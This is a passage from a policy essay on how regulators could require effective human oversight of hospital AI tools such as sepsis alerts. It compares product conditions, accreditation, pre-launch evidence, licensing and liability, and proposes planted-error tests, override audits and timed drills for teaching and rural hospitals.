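Monitoring also depends on which mistakes become visible. Investigators can reconstruct most collisions, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. Checking its credit scores only against borrowers' repayment records reveals defaults but not mistaken refusals. To estimate those, the bank could lend small amounts to a random sample of applicants just below the threshold and accept some losses. A hospital would have much more trouble justifying a similar experiment with patients.

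## How can a rule require oversight that fits each setting?

A rule can fit different settings if it specifies the result oversight must achieve and lets each site choose the method. Suppose a rule requires a doctor at the bedside within 15 minutes of every sepsis alert. A teaching hospital with a response team can comply, but a small hospital with no doctor on site overnight cannot. If the rule instead requires patients with probable sepsis to get antibiotics within an hour of the alert, the small hospital can comply by having a nurse examine the patient and a doctor order the drugs by phone.

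Methods are much easier to inspect than results. An inspector can read a hospital's staff rota and training records, but they won't show whether the night nurse would notice that a score relied on yesterday's blood count. Bauer argues that regulators can observe procedure, such as whether the hospital assigned and trained someone, but that procedure is a poor guide to whether that person could overturn a wrong output. Bauer adds that this ability declines when the system works well, presumably because staff get little practice at disagreeing with it. A hospital could therefore pass every inspection until a serious error showed that its staff couldn't correct the system.

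Regulators have five main designs to choose from:

| Design | What someone must prove | Who checks | How it can fail | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on product approval | The product is safe if hospitals meet stated conditions | The device regulator, before sale | Nobody checks the ward | The maker |
| Site accreditation | The hospital has sound arrangements for running AI | An accreditor, at intervals | The arrangements work only on paper | The hospital |
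| Evidence before launch | The hospital's own staff can oversee the system | The hospital, then an outside body | The hospital sets itself an easy test | The hospital |
| Licensing | The AI performs as well as clinicians, in exams and then under supervision | A national licensing office | Exam results don't carry over to the clinic | The developer, through fees |
| Liability | A defect or carelessness caused an injury | A court, afterwards | The patient never finds out or cannot prove it | The maker, hospital or insurer if the claim succeeds, otherwise the patient |

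### Conditions attached to the product

US law already lets the FDA restrict a device to certain facilities, or to people with specific training, if safe use requires it. The FDA could in principle authorise a sepsis alert only for hospitals that return blood counts within an hour and can start treatment at any time of day.

This design puts the work on the maker, which knows the software best and can spread the cost across its customers. It is hard to enforce, because the FDA does not routinely visit wards to see who answers alerts, and a maker has little reason to turn away a paying hospital. It works best for conditions that the software can check automatically, such as the age of a blood test.

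### Accrediting the hospital

An accreditor looks at the site, so it can see things a product regulator can't. In September 2025, the Joint Commission (the main US hospital accreditor) and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, a group of clinicians and companies) published guidance that CHAI (2025) presented as internal governance for health systems. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) summarises its seven elements. Under the guidance, hospitals should, among other things, set up an AI committee with a range of expertise, test models on local data, report AI activities and adverse events to the governing board, and monitor tools more often the closer they are to patient care.

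When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the Joint Commission had not made the guidance part of its accreditation requirements, which hospitals must meet to bill insurers. It launched a separate, voluntary certification in June 2026. Any health care organisation can apply, even one the Joint Commission doesn't accredit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) in New Jersey, the first health system to earn the certification, reports that reviewers looked at how it manages safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training.

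The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) notes that the certification does not cover individual AI products or uses. A certified hospital could therefore have an excellent committee and a sepsis alert that nobody answers at night. The Joint Commission also designed the programme for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics (Olsen, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, 2026). That breadth is useful, but a standard that suits every organisation can hardly include a response time for sepsis alerts.

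A narrower programme could go further. The American College of Radiology has announced an accreditation programme that will assess how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). US mammography accreditation is a good model for radiology to copy. The law requires mammography facilities to be accredited, and their accreditors examine a sample of actual mammograms as well as the paperwork. Facilities must also follow up positive results to find out which patients had cancer. An accreditor could similarly examine a sample of a hospital's responses to sepsis alerts.

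### Models that a hospital builds for itself

Rules for the site matter most where no rule covers the product. According to BioWorld's *US Senate evaluates site-specific use of AI in health care*, many American hospitals use algorithms tailored to their own patients, and these avoid FDA regulation because they are not distributed commercially.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, wants Congress to write a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that the three experts interviewed for the article supported the plan.

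A hospital using its own model may merit separate treatment because it knows the patients, controls the data feed and can repair faults quickly. But it would also be evaluating its own work, so the framework would need an outside check. Academic centres often belong to networks that include small hospitals, so a model built at the main campus could end up on a rural ward with a slower laboratory and no response team. Permission should therefore cover named sites rather than the whole institution.

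Laboratory testing offers a precedent. Hospital laboratories have long designed some of their own tests, and a federal law known as CLIA regulates the laboratories. FDA tried to regulate all these tests as devices, but a federal court struck down its rule. According to *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act* (2026), by the law firm Covington, a bill introduced in May 2026 is the first attempt in Congress since that decision to settle how these tests should be regulated. The firm describes the bill as markedly different from an earlier proposal to create a separate framework under FDA.

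CLIA's most useful feature for AI oversight is proficiency testing. For many tests, an outside programme sends the laboratory five samples three times a year without revealing the answers, and the laboratory usually has to get at least four right. The usual staff must test these samples alongside those from patients. Inspectors therefore learn whether the laboratory's results are correct as well as whether it has a testing procedure.

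### Evidence before launch

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show by experiment that people can oversee it. The agency would then need public approval. He wrote about government, so the proposal fits a public hospital better than a private one, where a regulator or accreditor would have to stand in for the public.

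Of the five designs, only this one directly addresses what Article 14 of the AI Act leaves out, because the hospital would have to produce evidence about its reviewers. It also makes managers responsible for proving that oversight works. But a hospital that has already bought the software will want to pass, so somebody else should write the test. Staff tested before launch also haven't yet had months of false alarms, so the hospital would need to repeat the test after perhaps six months and track overrides in between.

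According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price instead wants FDA and groups such as CHAI to evaluate how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to check random samples once it is on the market. For a sepsis alert, this could mean a trial on understaffed wards. If patients did well there, regulators would have less need to prove that every hospital's reviewers are vigilant, and the developer would pay for most of the evidence. But such a trial could rule out software that is safe with a good response team.

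### Licensing AI like a clinician

Palmieri and colleagues note that hospitals don't examine every doctor's competence from scratch, because state agencies license doctors, and that no such agency exists for AI. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed one in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman applied the plan to an AI system that provides primary care at a rural clinic:

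1. The system must score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams.
2. It then works in the clinic under supervision, like a doctor in training, while clinicians review a set number of its cases.
3. If it does well, it gets a licence for specified tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.
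4. The licence lasts one or two years, with monitoring throughout.

A new federal office would issue the licences and charge developers fees. Its certification would bind the states, which could still regulate matters such as supervision. In 2025, Eric Bressman made a similar argument for licensing generative AI. Patel and Blumenthal's proposal, which Craven reported, also draws on how clinicians train.

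The plan accounts for the setting. Bergman criticises federal review of AI models in general because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", meaning that the risk depends on where and how people use the system. But his example is a clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors, so it is unclear who would supervise the trial period. Remote clinicians could review the cases, though somebody would then have to check their work. A small clinic may also see too few serious cases in a year or two to support a decision on renewal.

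A medical exam cannot test a sepsis alert, so most of the plan, like FDA's competency approach, suits systems that act or hold conversations. The plan's most transferable idea is a temporary licence for one use at one site.

### Liability when oversight fails

Under liability law, a court looks at one injury and decides whether someone should pay for it. The prospect of paying gives AI makers and hospitals a reason to take care, without requiring a regulator to predict what each hospital needs.

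The EU is about to make claims against makers easier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the recast Product Liability Directive, which covers software and doesn't require an injured person to prove that the maker was careless. Bauer notes that the directive adds duties to disclose evidence. It also lets courts presume in some cases that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the maker of a sepsis alert refused a court order to hand over relevant evidence, the court could presume that the alert was defective. The maker also can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a nurse should have caught the fault.

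The directive does much less for a patient harmed by a failure of the hospital's oversight. An alert sold as catching 80% of cases is not defective merely because it missed one. If the alert worked and nobody answered it, the patient has to sue the hospital under national law and usually prove negligence. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make evidence easier to obtain in such cases, but withdrew it in February 2025.

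American courts judge doctors and hospitals by a standard of reasonable care, and Palmieri and colleagues expect the Joint Commission guidance to influence that standard. A doctor could cite the guidance to argue that the hospital was responsible. A hospital that cannot afford to follow it would be in a harder position, though courts may take limited resources into account. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that a November 2026 AMA brief assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health care organisations. This division is sensible, but it won't help a patient who never learns that an alert went unanswered.

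Contracts could fill part of the gap. Suppose a small hospital pays a remote service to answer its alerts overnight, and each failure costs the hospital €100,000. If the hospital can prove only half of the failures, a promise to repay proven losses covers half of the total. The service would have to promise €200,000 per proven failure to cover the full loss. Bauer, whose model uses the same logic, also shows the obstacle that courts may refuse to enforce a payment well above the actual loss. On Bauer's reading, US and Austrian law keep such payments close to compensation.

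### Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Before choosing a test, a regulator has to decide what counts as success. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding levels of effective oversight. In handover, people take over when the system fails. In error detection, they notice wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, people and software together do better than either alone. For a sepsis alert, a hospital could test handover by switching the alert off in a drill and checking whether staff resume manual screening. To test error detection, it would need alert outputs that contain errors for staff to find.

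The most direct way to give human overseers practice at catching errors is to plant some. At airports, software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into an X-ray of real luggage during normal work, then tells the screener whether they caught the weapon. Checking a fake picture takes a screener only a few seconds, but responding to a false sepsis alert would take a nurse much longer, so hospitals should plant errors only in simulations.

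The test also needs enough cases. The table shows how often a team would pass with at least 80% correct, assuming that its answers are independent:

| Share of errors the team really catches | Passes with at least 4 of 5 | Passes with at least 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 1% |
| 70% | 53% | 24% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% |

Nearly one in five teams that miss half of all errors would pass a test with five cases. A test with twenty cases separates good and bad teams fairly well, and four nurses could handle five each. Small hospitals see too few real cases to measure the software's sensitivity, but they can still run this test because a simulation can supply as many patients as needed.

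Staff may try harder in a drill, and a hospital could coach them on known scenarios. An outside body could reduce coaching by writing new cases each year. Nurses may also fear that managers will use the results against them. The hospital should report results for the team and use individual results only for training, since the test is meant to show whether the oversight arrangement works.

Override audits cover real work, including the fatigue that a drill can't reproduce. The override rate alone doesn't show whether nurses dismiss the right alerts. Suppose that 15 of 100 sepsis alerts are correct and two nurses each dismiss 80. One dismisses only false alerts, while the other dismisses alerts at random, including about 12 of the correct ones. To tell the nurses apart, someone has to read the records of patients whose alerts they dismissed. The reviewers should not know how each patient fared,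 because a dismissal looks much worse to someone who knows that the patient later died. They should also read some records of patients whom the software never flagged, or the audit will miss errors of omission.

Timed simulations test the whole response. An observer starts the clock when a simulated alert arrives and stops it when the antibiotic is ready to give. The drill should sometimes begin while the nurse is busy with another patient and the pharmacy is closed. Drills take staff away from their work, so the hospital must arrange cover, which is hardest on the shifts that most need testing.

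### One sepsis alert in two hospitals

Suppose a teaching hospital and a small rural hospital use the same alert. A common rule could require each of them to show, for day and night shifts separately, that:

- when a doctor confirms shock or probable sepsis, the patient gets antibiotics within an hour of the alert;
- staff catch at least 16 of 20 planted errors in a yearly simulation;
- staff can return to manual screening within 30 minutes if the alert fails.

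These numbers are only illustrative, and a regulator would need trial evidence to set them. The duties that follow would differ:

| | Teaching hospital | Small hospital, no doctor on site overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Response | A team reaches the bedside within 15 minutes | A nurse examines the patient, and a named doctor answers the phone within 10 minutes |
| Authority | The team can order tests and treatment | The doctor can order antibiotics by phone, and the nurse can request a transfer |
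| Alert threshold | Low enough to catch more cases, if the team can keep up | High enough for the nurses on duty to answer every alert |
| Timed drills | Several alerts at once, including at shift changes | One alert while the nurse is busy, with a real call to the doctor |
| Audit of dismissed alerts | A random sample of 300 a year | All of them, with a reviewer from another hospital |
| Evidence of accuracy | Its own yearly estimate of missed cases | Pooled results from similar hospitals, plus its own input checks and alert counts |
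| Power to switch off | A senior clinician on duty | The nurse in charge, who then informs the doctor |

Overnight, the small hospital might need 5 minutes to notice the alert, 10 to examine the patient, 10 to reach the doctor and 20 to prepare the antibiotic, for a total of 45 minutes. US rules allow many small rural hospitals to cover emergencies with an on-call clinician who can arrive within 30 minutes, or 60 in some remote areas. If the clinician had to come in before ordering the drug, the total could reach 75 minutes, or 105 in the remote areas. The hospital's compliance therefore depends more on phone orders and a stock of antibiotics on the ward than on the software.

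The teaching hospital has an easier job in some respects, but junior doctors rotate through it, and several alerts can arrive together. Ward nurses may also stop examining flagged patients themselves because they expect the team to do it.

The audits would take little time. If the small hospital gets 20 alerts a month and dismisses 80% of them, a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each dismissal needs 48 hours a year. The teaching hospital's sample of 300 would take 75 hours. If that sample contained no wrongly dismissed alerts, the true share of dismissals that were wrong would probably be below 1%.

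### Would strict site rules deprive small hospitals of useful tools?

Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues think many of them may be unable to follow the Joint Commission guidance. A small hospital that faces a long list of tests may not buy the alert. Its patients would then lose a warning that could have been valuable because the hospital has so few staff to notice when patients are getting worse.

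*Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, by the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues that something similar already happens with product rules: developers remove time-sensitive alerts and avoid giving specific probabilities so that FDA won't treat their software as a device, which leaves clinicians with weaker tools. The think tank's claim that this worsens patients' outcomes is harder to establish. Site rules could even help here, because FDA might accept a more powerful alert that only prepared hospitals could switch on.

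One reply to the access objection is that an alert does little good where nobody can act on it. That is true, but a nurse who gets a warning at 2 a.m. can at least phone a doctor or arrange a transfer earlier.

A better approach is to make the required evidence depend on what the hospital wants to stop doing. At 20 alerts a month and ten minutes each, the small hospital would spend less than three and a half hours a month checking them. If its nurses keep up their manual screening, the alert mostly adds a second chance to notice sepsis. The danger is greater if the hospital drops manual screening and takes the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is fine. A rule could therefore let the hospital add the alert after a short test of the data feed and the overnight response, but require the full set of tests before it cuts back on screening. Nurses might still become less careful once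 they have the alert, so the audits should include unflagged patients from the start.

Sharing the work would also lower the cost. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says that health systems waste time and money testing poor models and cannot compare basic facts, such as which inputs each of dozens of sepsis models uses. One organisation could publish those facts for everyone and write the planted-error cases. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms for similar reasons. Palmieri and colleagues report that the Trump administration opposes the idea, and that critics fear an industry-heavy group could entrench dominant vendors. A public body, or several competing laboratories, would reduce that risk.

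A small hospital would have to run its own drill to check whether the on-call doctor answers the phone at night, because a central laboratory can't test that. The AI system's maker or a public fund could pay for staff to cover the ward during the drill.
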